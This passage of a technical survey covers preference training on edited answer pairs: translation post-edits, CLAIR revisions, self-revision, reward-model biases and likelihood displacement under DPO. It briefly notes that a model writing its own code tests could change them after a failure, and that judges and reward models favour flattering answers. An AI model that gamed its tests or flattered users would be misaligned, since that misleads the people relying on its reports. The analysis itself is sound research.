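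The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations, in its version without reference translations. Higher is better.

| Training of Tower-Base | Raw translation | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not used | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on post-edits | discarded | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | losing answer | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then IPO with a fine-tuning term | losing answer | 97.57 | 94.76 |

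For both languages, the best results came from training the model to copy the post-edits first and then training it on the pairs. The second stage added 0.56 points for German and 1.21 for Russian. Both gains were statistically significant, though part of them may come from the extra round of training. In Russian, IPO alone did badly because Tower-Base often translated its own instructions instead of the source text. Preference training doesn't necessarily make either answer likely, so a model that can't yet do the task needs examples to copy. Editors had also left 5,263 of the 9,290 Russian translations unchanged, and a pair of identical answers contributes nothing to a preference loss.

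The losing answers helped less in a later experiment. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, worked with company documents and a dictionary that often lists several German translations for one English term. "Transfer" has 27, including one for goods and another for data. The researchers selected 123,518 examples in which the machine had used a valid translation of a term and the editor had replaced it with another from the dictionary. These pairs are close to the ideal of a single relevant difference, although an editor may have changed other words in the sentence.

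After supervised fine-tuning on the post-edits, the model chose the right term 53.7% of the time and repeated the exact mistake in the old machine translation 34.4% of the time. The best combination of fine-tuning and preference training against those mistakes chose the right term only 56.3% of the time. Further fine-tuning on the term words alone, without any losing answers, reached 56.1%, so the corrected text could provide nearly all of the improvement.

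### Edits of another model's work

Post-edits also become outdated as translation models improve. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, which wanted to train a newer, better model but had post-edits of older systems' output. Editors repair a sentence without retranslating it, so the result keeps much of the old system's vocabulary and sentence structure. The edited translation may follow the company's style guide better than the new model's output does but still be worse overall.

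The researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 24,000 such pairs for English to Hindi, then measured the share of translations that passed all seven of their automatic quality checks. Supervised fine-tuning on the post-edits raised this share by 1.8 percentage points. DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs, and did no better on 10,000 Turkish pairs. An objective built for this situation, which tends to lower the probability of both answers, raised the share by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish. The edits therefore contained useful information, even though the edited translations were poor examples to imitate.

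In CLAIR, the target model writes the losing answer and a stronger model revises it, so the losing answer contains the target model's own mistakes and the winning answer is probably better than what the target model would write. This advantage lasts only as long as the target model stays the same. If developers reuse a CLAIR dataset for a newer model, the losing answers contain another model's mistakes, and the winning answers may be worse than the newer model's own.

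### Revisions by the target model

If the target model revises its own answers, developers need neither a stronger model nor human editors. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model first answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. Developers then have it criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it accordingly. They can repeat this with other principles from a list called a constitution.

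D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count Constitutional AI among the methods that create preferences through revision. But the original method uses the revised answers for supervised fine-tuning and discards the first answers. Its preference pairs come from a later stage, in which a model compares two newly sampled answers. Developers could keep the first answer as the rejected one, but many of the resulting pairs would differ by more than a minimal revision. If the first answer explains how to read a partner's messages in secret, a harmless revision will share little with it except the topic.

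Self-revision works only if the model can recognise what is wrong. Meta's developers ran into this problem when they trained the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming solutions, which didn't help and sometimes made it worse (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). They therefore used software to check each solution for errors and run it against tests. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

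Each of these repaired solutions could have formed a preference pair with its failed version, and the test results would have supported the label. Meta instead did supervised fine-tuning on the dialogues that passed every check, so the failed code did not serve as a losing answer. The labels could still have been wrong, because the model also wrote the tests and could change them after a failure.

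Developers can also get both answers from the target model without any revision. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of making pairs that teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. In both, the losing answer is the fine-tuned model's usual response. The winning answer is a refusal written either by a person or by the same model when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) leads it to refuse. The developers chose the model's own refusals. A plausible advantage is that both answers then share a vocabulary and style, which makes the decision to refuse stand out more. But the model writes the refusal from scratch, so these pairs fall between revision and ordinary sampling.

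### Costs and tools

Revising costs more than judging because the model must write a whole answer rather than just a verdict. Jiang and colleagues estimate that revising 61,135 UltraFeedback answers with a guide cost $876, at $0.01 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.03 per 1,000 tokens written. One can use their average lengths to estimate the cost of the alternatives. The first two rows of the table assume equally long instructions in each case and a guide as long as the revised answer.

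| Task | Tokens read per pair | Tokens written per pair | Cost of 61,135 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two answers | 728 | 1 | about $450 |
| Revise an answer without a guide | 493 | 235 | about $730 |
| Revise an answer with a guide | 728 | 235 | $876 |

The relative difference in cost shrinks if the model reasons first, as both the judge and the reviser do in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments. Using 200 tokens of reasoning per pair adds about $370 to each row, so revising without a guide costs about 35% more than judging. Judging also requires a second answer from the target model, which takes little compute if the model is small. Guided revision requires a good answer, so it best suits developers who already have a preference dataset or a set of correct solutions. They may not have to revise all of it, since Jiang and colleagues saw the largest gains when the modified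 share of the data rose from 0% to 20%, and results levelled off beyond 80%.

Human editing costs much more. At the rates in Kaushik and colleagues' study ($0.65 and about five minutes per revision), 29,000 revisions would cost about $19,000 and take about 2,400 hours. That study used film reviews, which are easier to edit than answers about medicine or programming. Post-edits of machine translations are the exception, since translation companies already pay for them.

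Developers can run CLAIR's revision step with the open-source library distilabel, version 1.4.0 or later, as Argilla's documentation page *Contrastive Learning From AI Revisions (CLAIR)* explains. The user supplies prompts and answers and chooses a reviser, which in the sample code is the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The sample revises ten losing answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the dataset that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues released. Anyone training a different model should first have that model answer the prompts, which distilabel can do in the same run. TRL, a widely used library from Hugging Face, provides the APO objectives for training.

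## Whether a revision changes only what it should

In an ideal edited pair, the winning answer is the losing answer with one fault removed and nothing else changed. Researchers who study causation call such a text a counterfactual. To produce such pairs, CLAIR instructs GPT-4-turbo to copy every part that needs no correction, but the model may not follow this instruction closely. Developers can check how much of the text changed and which other properties changed along with the fault.

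### Measuring the overlap

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the two answers in each pair with two measures. Token-level Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both answers, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other.

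"The year 2100 will be a leap year" and "The year 2100 will not be a leap year" share seven different words, and only the second contains "not". If each word is one token, their Jaccard similarity is 7/8, or 87.5%. Their Levenshtein distance is 4 because the second sentence adds three letters and a space.

The table gives the averages for CLAIR and for three other datasets that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built from the same prompts.

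| Pairs | Jaccard similarity (%) | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| Two answers by the target model, with a judge | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Two answers by other models, with a judge | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Target model's answer and a stronger model's unrevised answer | 24.35 | 1,607 |

CLAIR has the closest pairs on both measures. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe its lead as wide, which is true compared with the unrevised answers of a stronger model. Compared with judged on-policy pairs, CLAIR's pairs are only 4 points more similar and differ by 12% fewer character edits. Two answers that one model writes to the same prompt already share much of their vocabulary and formatting.

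The revisions are also larger than "minimal" suggests. If both answers contain equally many different tokens, a similarity of 43% means that about 60% of the tokens in each answer also occur in the other. For judged on-policy pairs, the share is 56%. A distance of 1,108 characters equals roughly 180 inserted English words.

The measures disagree about which dataset comes second. Jaccard similarity ignores word order and repetition, while Levenshtein distance tends to grow with answer length. The judged off-policy pairs may therefore have a low Levenshtein distance partly because their answers are shorter.

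Neither measure shows whether the differences are relevant. In the pair about restaurants in Paris, correcting the count from 2 to 3 takes one character edit, while changing "we can use" to "let's consider" takes nine and improves nothing. A dataset could score well on both measures even if most of its edits were equally pointless.

### What else a reviser changes

GPT-4-turbo also lengthened the Paris answer from roughly 140 words to 170. Besides the remark about Paris as a culinary capital, it added sentences that only comment on the count, such as "This frequency underscores the city's significance in the list".

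The judge for the on-policy pairs, like the reviser, had instructions to favour engaging answers. But a judge can only choose between answers the target model has already written, whereas a reviser can add flourishes the model would never have produced.

Models trained on CLAIR pairs also write longer answers. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers grew by an average of 966 characters with CLAIR pairs and 341 with judged on-policy pairs. With APO-zero, one of the anchored objectives, the increases were 520 and 484. The increase therefore depends on the training objective as well as the revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that developers could tell the reviser not to lengthen answers.

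Style is harder to control. In CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo rewrites every winning answer and none of the losing ones, so any habit of wording or punctuation it introduces systematically distinguishes winners from losers. The target model can then lower its loss by writing more like GPT-4-turbo, even if its answers don't improve.

### Rewriting twice

The same problem affects researchers who use rewrites to find out what a reward model rewards. To measure the effect of length, for example, they can have a language model lengthen an answer and then compare the two scores. If the language model also corrects the spelling, the difference in scores reflects both changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) by rewriting every answer twice, first to change an attribute and then to change it back.

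Let y be an original answer that has the attribute, y′ a rewrite without it, and y″ a rewrite of y′ that restores it. With R for the reward model's score, the estimates are:

- one rewrite: R(y) − R(y′)
- two rewrites: R(y″) − R(y′)

If the rewriter always corrects spelling, neither y′ nor y″ has spelling errors, so the correction affects the first difference but not the second.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to those that did, then had GPT-4o change the opening. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the "It was", the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of the initial vowel is therefore −2.0 with a single rewrite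 and 0 with a double rewrite. Across the dataset, adding more typing errors made the single-rewrite estimate less accurate, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In one of Reber and colleagues' examples with real data, a casually typed answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, but when GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.163. About three quarters of the apparent reward for length therefore remained after the extra length was gone, likely because GPT-4o had also tidied the formatting of the list. For several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting than by comparing long answers with short ones.

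They prove that the method is correct on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Either assumption can fail. GPT-4o may correct typing errors in both directions, but a model that adds examples when it lengthens an answer will probably remove them when it shortens the answer. The method then counts the examples as part of the effect of length.

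Some texts also lack the attribute. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. In the final version, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Requesting a more engaging answer about a table of restaurants may produce similar inventions.

Only the winning answer in a CLAIR pair is a rewrite, because the losing answer is the original. Developers could have GPT-4-turbo put the original faults back into the revision and use the result as the losing answer, so that both answers have GPT-4-turbo's style. But the losing answer would then no longer be the target model's own text. Jiang and colleagues also got little benefit from answers that a language model had made worse on purpose.

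### Which additions raise scores

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to study five features common in language model output: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs in which one version had more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

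The models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but the longer version in only 60.1%. Across all features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with it in more than 50% of cases on jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% on lists, which people mostly liked too. A reviser that adds a list may therefore improve the answer, even if the list doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

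The language models chose the more flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If revisers share this preference, they may add agreement and praise as improvements. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the models only as judges, so this is a guess.

Even in this study, the edits sometimes changed more than one feature. In a sample pair for length, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and lower cortisol levels, so it is also more informative and more technical. Double rewriting won't separate length from these other features if the shortened version loses the same details.

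The researchers then fine-tuned reward models on additional pairs in which the version with more of the feature was the losing answer. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank the better of two answers higher, stayed about the same.

### Training on relevant and irrelevant differences

Edited pairs can thus teach a reward model to ignore a known feature, but developers don't always know which features are misleading. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called Crome that needs no list of misleading features. It starts from the qualities that should matter:

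1. A language model names the qualities that should determine how good an answer to the question is, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. The language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, with as few other changes as possible. The better version becomes the winner.
3. Software attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. The researchers keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and add them to the original data.

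The ties deal with unintended changes. A clearer explanation is often longer, so a pair meant to teach clarity can also teach length. If the question is about something else entirely, neither explanation is a good answer, but one is still longer. The loss for a tie with score difference Δ is

loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.693, and rises to 0.813 at Δ = 1. Training therefore pushes the reward model not to score an answer higher for the extra length, at least when neither answer fits the question.

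Srivastava and colleagues took the original data from UltraFeedback and made the edits with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent for reward models that are based on Gemma-2-9B-IT and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions.

| Training | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
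| Original pairs | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome also had the highest overall scores with other base models, but RRM sometimes did better on difficult chat. The improvement doesn't seem to depend on a very strong editor, since Crome scored 85.2 overall, compared with 82.5 for RRM, when the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini.

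When the researchers trained on the edits without ties, the reward model did worse than with any kind of tie they tried. This suggests that the edited pairs still contained misleading differences, which the ties helped offset. Ties between an answer and its paraphrase helped less on RewardBench than ties under an unrelated question. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

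The reward model might learn only that all answers to the wrong question are equally bad, and still reward length when answers do address the question. A test with reworded inputs, such as paraphrases and answers with irrelevant text added, partly addresses this concern. Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of 23 types of rewording, none of which it had trained on. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the original RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower.

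Srivastava and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the number of misleading features hardly affects the error. It assumes that changing a relevant quality never changes a misleading feature. Their own example of clarity and length violates this assumption, so the case for Crome depends on the experiments.

### Correcting a finished reward model

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers to correct a reward model without retraining it. Such a model turns an answer into a list of numbers h, and its last layer scores the answer as a weighted sum w · h plus a constant. BiasReducer changes only the weights w.

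It first trains a small network to recognise seven attributes in h, including length, confidence and sycophancy. The training data combine natural differences between answers with rewrites that raise or lower most of the attributes. Rewrites also share traces of the rewriter, so the network has a separate output for these traces. For verbosity and for emojis and exclamation marks, the researchers also subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite.

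For each attribute, they then find the direction C in which h varies with it, and reduce the weights along that direction:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

With w = (2, 1), C = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the new weights are (0, 1), so the score no longer depends on the first number. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each attribute and limit how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects the attributes to correct from the answers and their scores, without using the preference labels.

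The table gives average accuracy in percent for five reward models on three tests of superficial preferences. It compares the version of BiasReducer that combines several corrections with fine-tuning on pairs whose answers differ in the same attributes.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuning on edited pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.0 | 50.8 |
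| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 70.5 | 73.9 |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the least convincing. This test set contains only pairs in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the other and with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favoured the shorter answer would get every pair right, while BiasReducer gets 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

Training a language model with the corrected rewards is a better test. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, averaged 331 words per answer when trained with the original reward model and 285 with the corrected one. The quality rating, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers also became shorter, and their rating barely changed (from 4.02 to 4.01). In at least these two cases, Liu and colleagues reduced the reward for length without a loss of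 judged quality.

### Reverting edits one at a time

These methods estimate the average effect of an attribute over many answers. In a single pair, the label applies to all the edits together, so the corrected count in the Paris answer may have outweighed a slightly harmful remark about culinary capitals.

A developer can measure what a single edit contributes by undoing it, keeping all the others and scoring the answer again. Suppose the full revision scores 5.0. If it scores 3.0 without the corrected count and 5.5 without the remark about Paris, the correction raises the score by 2.0 and the remark lowers it by 0.5. The developer could then delete the remark and use the result as the winning answer.

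Undoing each edit separately requires only one additional score per edit, but it can miss useful edits that overlap. If two edits each clear up the same ambiguity, undoing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so both look useless. Testing every combination would reveal the overlap, but ten edits have 1,024 combinations. The judge or reward model may also give a higher score to an edit that adds jargon, even if people would dislike it. For facts and calculations, it is safer to check them directly.

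Some edits also have to be undone together. GPT-4-turbo's corrected sentence in the Paris answer gives the count as 3 and names the three restaurants. Restoring the 2 but keeping the names would make the sentence contradict itself, and the lower score would be partly due to that contradiction.

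## Why ordinary training can fail on nearly identical answers

DPO can go wrong even when the reviser works perfectly and the two answers in each pair differ only in one relevant correction. Because the answers are so similar, training can lower the probability of both while the loss falls, and a third answer that is worse than either may become more likely. This is the main technical objection to minimal contrast.

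### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the winning answers. The definition also works for a single pair:

log π_after(y_w | x) < log π_before(y_w | x)

Since the gap has widened, the losing answer's likelihood must have fallen even further. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report the phenomenon, including D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' paper introducing CLAIR.

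Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the winning answer. For example, a model loses nothing by moving from "2100 will not be a leap year" to "2100 won't be a leap year". Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic if the answers that gain probability are much worse. For example, the model might stop writing the losing answer "2100 will be a leap year" but become more likely to write "Yes, it's a leap year". In mathematics, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic. Razin and colleagues suggest that catastrophic displacement explains why DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests in several earlier studies.

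### How a third answer gains

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers h, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of numbers W, called its unembedding. The model scores a token by taking the inner product W · h, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The token's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all tokens.

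Take a vocabulary of three words, each with two numbers. The first number stands for how negative the word is and the second for how plain it is. DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". If only h changes, the gap between the two scores widens fastest when h moves in the direction

W_No − W_Never = (2, 2) − (3, 0) = (−1, 2)

which means less negative and plainer. The table shows the result of many small steps that together move h from (2, 2) to (−0.5, 7).

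| Word | W | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 2) | 8 | 88% | 13 | 12% |
| Never | (3, 0) | 6 | 12% | −1.5 | about 0% |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | 0 | 0.03% | 15 | 88% |

"Yes" is much less negative than "No" and just as plain, so it gains more from this change. The probability of "No" first rises to 99%, because "Never" loses probability faster than "Yes" gains it, but by the end of training the model usually answers "Yes". Training has still succeeded by two measures, since with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.252 and the gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 2 to 14.5.

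Subtracting W_Never cancels most of what the two words have in common. The argument for minimal contrast is that such cancellation keeps irrelevant features out of the update. But here the shared feature is negation, which separates "No" from "Yes", and the update does nothing to preserve it.

The example keeps the words' own numbers, their unembeddings, fixed. In real training they change too, which adds a push in favour of "No". Ren and Sutherland had earlier proposed that displacement comes from a squeezing effect, in which lowering the losing answer's probability moves it mainly to tokens that are already likely. In the simple model they analysed, h stays fixed and only the unembeddings change. Razin and colleagues prove that the winning token can never become less likely in that model, because the push in its favour offsets the squeeze. A full explanation therefore has to include changes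 in h.

### Small edits and DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues gave an early account of the problem in *Smaug* (2024). According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause likelihood displacement.

DPO can lower the score of a correct word that both answers share. Before the first edit, the updates from the two answers cancel exactly, but after it they may not. Take "leap" in "will not be a leap year" (winning) and "will be a leap year" (losing). Apart from a factor common to both answers, DPO pushes a token's score up in the winning answer and down in the losing one, each time by 1 minus the token's probability. If the model gives "leap" a probability of 0.95 in the winning answer and 0.80 in the losing one, the pushes are 0.05 up and 0.20 down. The text before "leap" is almost the same in both answers, so the hidden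 embeddings are probably similar and each push affects both answers. If the pushes carried over completely, the net push on "leap" would be 0.15 down in both answers, although the word is correct in both.

When the edit comes early in a long answer, hundreds of shared words can follow it. Training pushes their probability down only if the model gives them a lower probability after the mistake than after the correction. If the correction is more unexpected than the mistake and makes the shared words less probable, the net push is upwards.

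Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to the DPO loss. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, give the formula as

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − λ × max(0, log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x)]))

The penalty is zero while the winning answer is at least as likely as it is under the reference model, and it grows as the likelihood falls below that level. Ociepa and colleagues set β to 0.05 and λ to 2.5. Suppose the winning answer's log-probability falls from −120 to −123 and the losing answer's from −100 to −108. Then r_w − r_l is 0.25 and the DPO loss is 0.576, which is lower than at the start. The penalty is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, so the DPO-Positive loss is 7.25. With these settings, once the winning answer's likelihood is below its starting level, the push to raise it is 51 times as strong as the push to lower the losing answer's.

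Ociepa and colleagues write that DPO-Positive has outperformed DPO in earlier tests, particularly on pairs with small edit distances. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO-Positive has an extra setting, λ, for developers to tune. DPO-Positive's penalty also doesn't prevent the losing answer from becoming more likely along with the winning one. Some anchored objectives, including a version of APO, are meant to prevent this.

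Ociepa and colleagues used DPO-Positive to train Bielik 11B v2, a Polish language model, after also trying DPO and several other objectives. They say they chose it because DPO can make winning answers less likely when the two answers barely differ. However, Bielik's 72,000 pairs came from human annotators and several language models, and the team discarded every pair whose quality scores were less than two points apart on a scale from 0 to 10, so this was not a test of DPO-Positive on edited pairs.

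### Training on a single word

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to small models, long answers, training on many pairs at once, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it occurs without these complications. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement, with a single token as the answer. They first gave the model brief supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt.

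The table gives the preferred word's probability at the start and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no", several forms of "yes" |
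| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to forms of the same answer that differ only in capital letters or a space before the word. Opposite or unrelated answers gained probability when the two words in the pair had similar meanings. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO, the objective that aims for a fixed gap, so neither the fine-tuning nor DPO's particular loss explains the problem.

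Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem about the single-token case. At any moment in training, the winning token's log-probability is under more downward pressure the larger this sum is:

W_w · W_l + Σ π(z | x) × W_z · (W_w − W_l)

The first term measures how similar the unembeddings of the winning and losing tokens are. The sum runs over all other tokens z and is large if tokens that are already likely point in the direction W_w − W_l. The tokens that point most strongly in this direction also gain the most, as "Yes" did in the three-word example.

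### The CHES score

In longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues prove that it involves an inner product for every combination of a position in the winning answer with a position in either answer. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. In the models and datasets they examined, most coefficients were positive, so they set all of them to 1 to get a simple measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the winning answer, and H_l is the same sum for the losing answer, then

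CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher score predicts more displacement. Two identical answers score 0. If the two answers' embeddings are similar on average, the score is positive when the losing answer has twice as many tokens, since H_l is then about 2 × H_w, and negative when it has half as many. High-scoring pairs in real data often had a longer losing answer. To remove this effect, a second version of the score divides H_w and H_l by the number of tokens in their respective answers.

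To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, the dataset that also supplied CLAIR's prompts. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained three models with DPO on each group separately. Displacement increased with each step up the ranking. Winning answers became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

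Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict when training would make winning answers less likely. When the researchers ranked the pairs by edit distance relative to length, winning answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. Comparing only the last hidden embedding of each answer did no better.

This is good evidence that text overlap predicts displacement poorly in ordinary preference data, but weaker evidence about edited pairs. UltraFeedback's answers are generated separately, so even the pairs with the smallest edit distance may differ by more than a one-word correction. Pal and colleagues' finding about small edits in controlled settings is compatible with both results.

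### Safety training that made models less safe

Razin and colleagues then looked for harm in a realistic task, teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred over any other answer, and if both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one.

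After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out test prompts. The data contained no pair in which a harmful answer was preferred to a refusal. But in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training pushed down the probability of one refusal in favour of another, as with "No" and "Never", and the probability moved to answers that complied.

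Two remedies prevented the fall in refusal rates. One was adding a supervised fine-tuning term that directly raises the winning answer's probability to the loss. The other was keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates more than the added term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

The filter mostly removed pairs whose answers were both of the same type. The labels on those pairs had little to do with safety, and the results were similar when the researchers picked the winner at random. So the experiment doesn't distinguish between two possible faults in the data: the answers were too similar for DPO, and most labels were irrelevant to the goal. Razin and colleagues' theory attributes the displacement itself to similarity, but a developer who wants more refusals would have good reason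 to drop such pairs anyway.

### Whether the two recommendations conflict

Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs with sufficiently distinct answers. CLAIR's instruction to the reviser is to change as little as possible. These recommendations seem to contradict each other.

Part of the contradiction arises because "similar" can mean different things. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers blame similar answers for displacement but measure similarity in different ways. Two refusals can share few words and still have the same effect for the user. "2100 will be a leap year" and "2100 will not be a leap year" share almost every word but contradict each other. CLAIR is designed to produce pairs whose text overlaps but which differ in a relevant way, whereas most of the harmful pairs in the refusal experiment had no relevant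 difference.

This doesn't remove the conflict, because the CHES score depends on the model's hidden embeddings and doesn't measure meaning or textual overlap. A light edit probably leaves most of these embeddings nearly unchanged. Two identical answers have a length-adjusted score of 0, which is also the highest possible score for any two answers whose averaged embeddings have the same magnitude. A light edit should therefore score close to the maximum, even if it reverses the meaning.

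Longer revisions lower the original CHES score. In the example about restaurants in Paris, the losing answer was about 18% shorter than GPT-4-turbo's revision. If both answers had the same average embedding, the score would be about −0.18 × H_w · H_w, which predicts less displacement than if the answers were equally long. The words added in CLAIR's revisions make the pairs less minimal, but could also make them safer for DPO. Developers could check this by computing the scores for a set of CLAIR pairs, which takes only one pass of the target model over the data.

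The two answers in a CLAIR pair also overlap only slightly more than two answers sampled from the same model, which is the kind of pair used in the refusal experiment. If similarity makes CLAIR data risky, ordinary on-policy data carry much of the same risk.

The conflict seems real for plain DPO, and DPO's weak results on CLAIR pairs are consistent with it. But the advice to use distinct answers may not apply to other losses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that winning answers hardly lost probability under an objective that includes a fine-tuning term, although it didn't test the same setup without the term. Developers can therefore change either the pairs or the loss. Distinct pairs did better in the refusal experiment, where the model had little to learn from the similar pairs. A CLAIR pair may contain a correction the developer wants to keep, which is a reason to change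 the loss.

### Small quality gaps and difficult pairs

More recent papers report that DPO also does badly on "difficult" pairs. They define difficulty by something other than how small the edit is, so their results are not necessarily further evidence against small edits.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define how close two answers are by the difference in their quality. UltraFeedback includes a rating for each answer, and in about half of the pairs the ratings differ by less than one point. They divided the dataset into three groups by this difference and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the difference, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

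Developers often discard such pairs. Pang and colleagues instead train with DPO on the pairs with larger rating gaps, then use the rest for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy the winning answer and the losing one is ignored. In UltraFeedback, the rest are the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than half a point. The combined method did better than DPO on three benchmarks. When two answers are almost equally good, there is little reason to train the model against the worse one, but the better one can still be a useful example.

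Pang and colleagues suggest that training on nearly identical answers is unstable. But they selected pairs by rating, not by wording. It is equally plausible that training is unstable because the labels are less reliable when the ratings are close. Their experiment therefore tests small gaps in quality, not small edits that make an answer much better.

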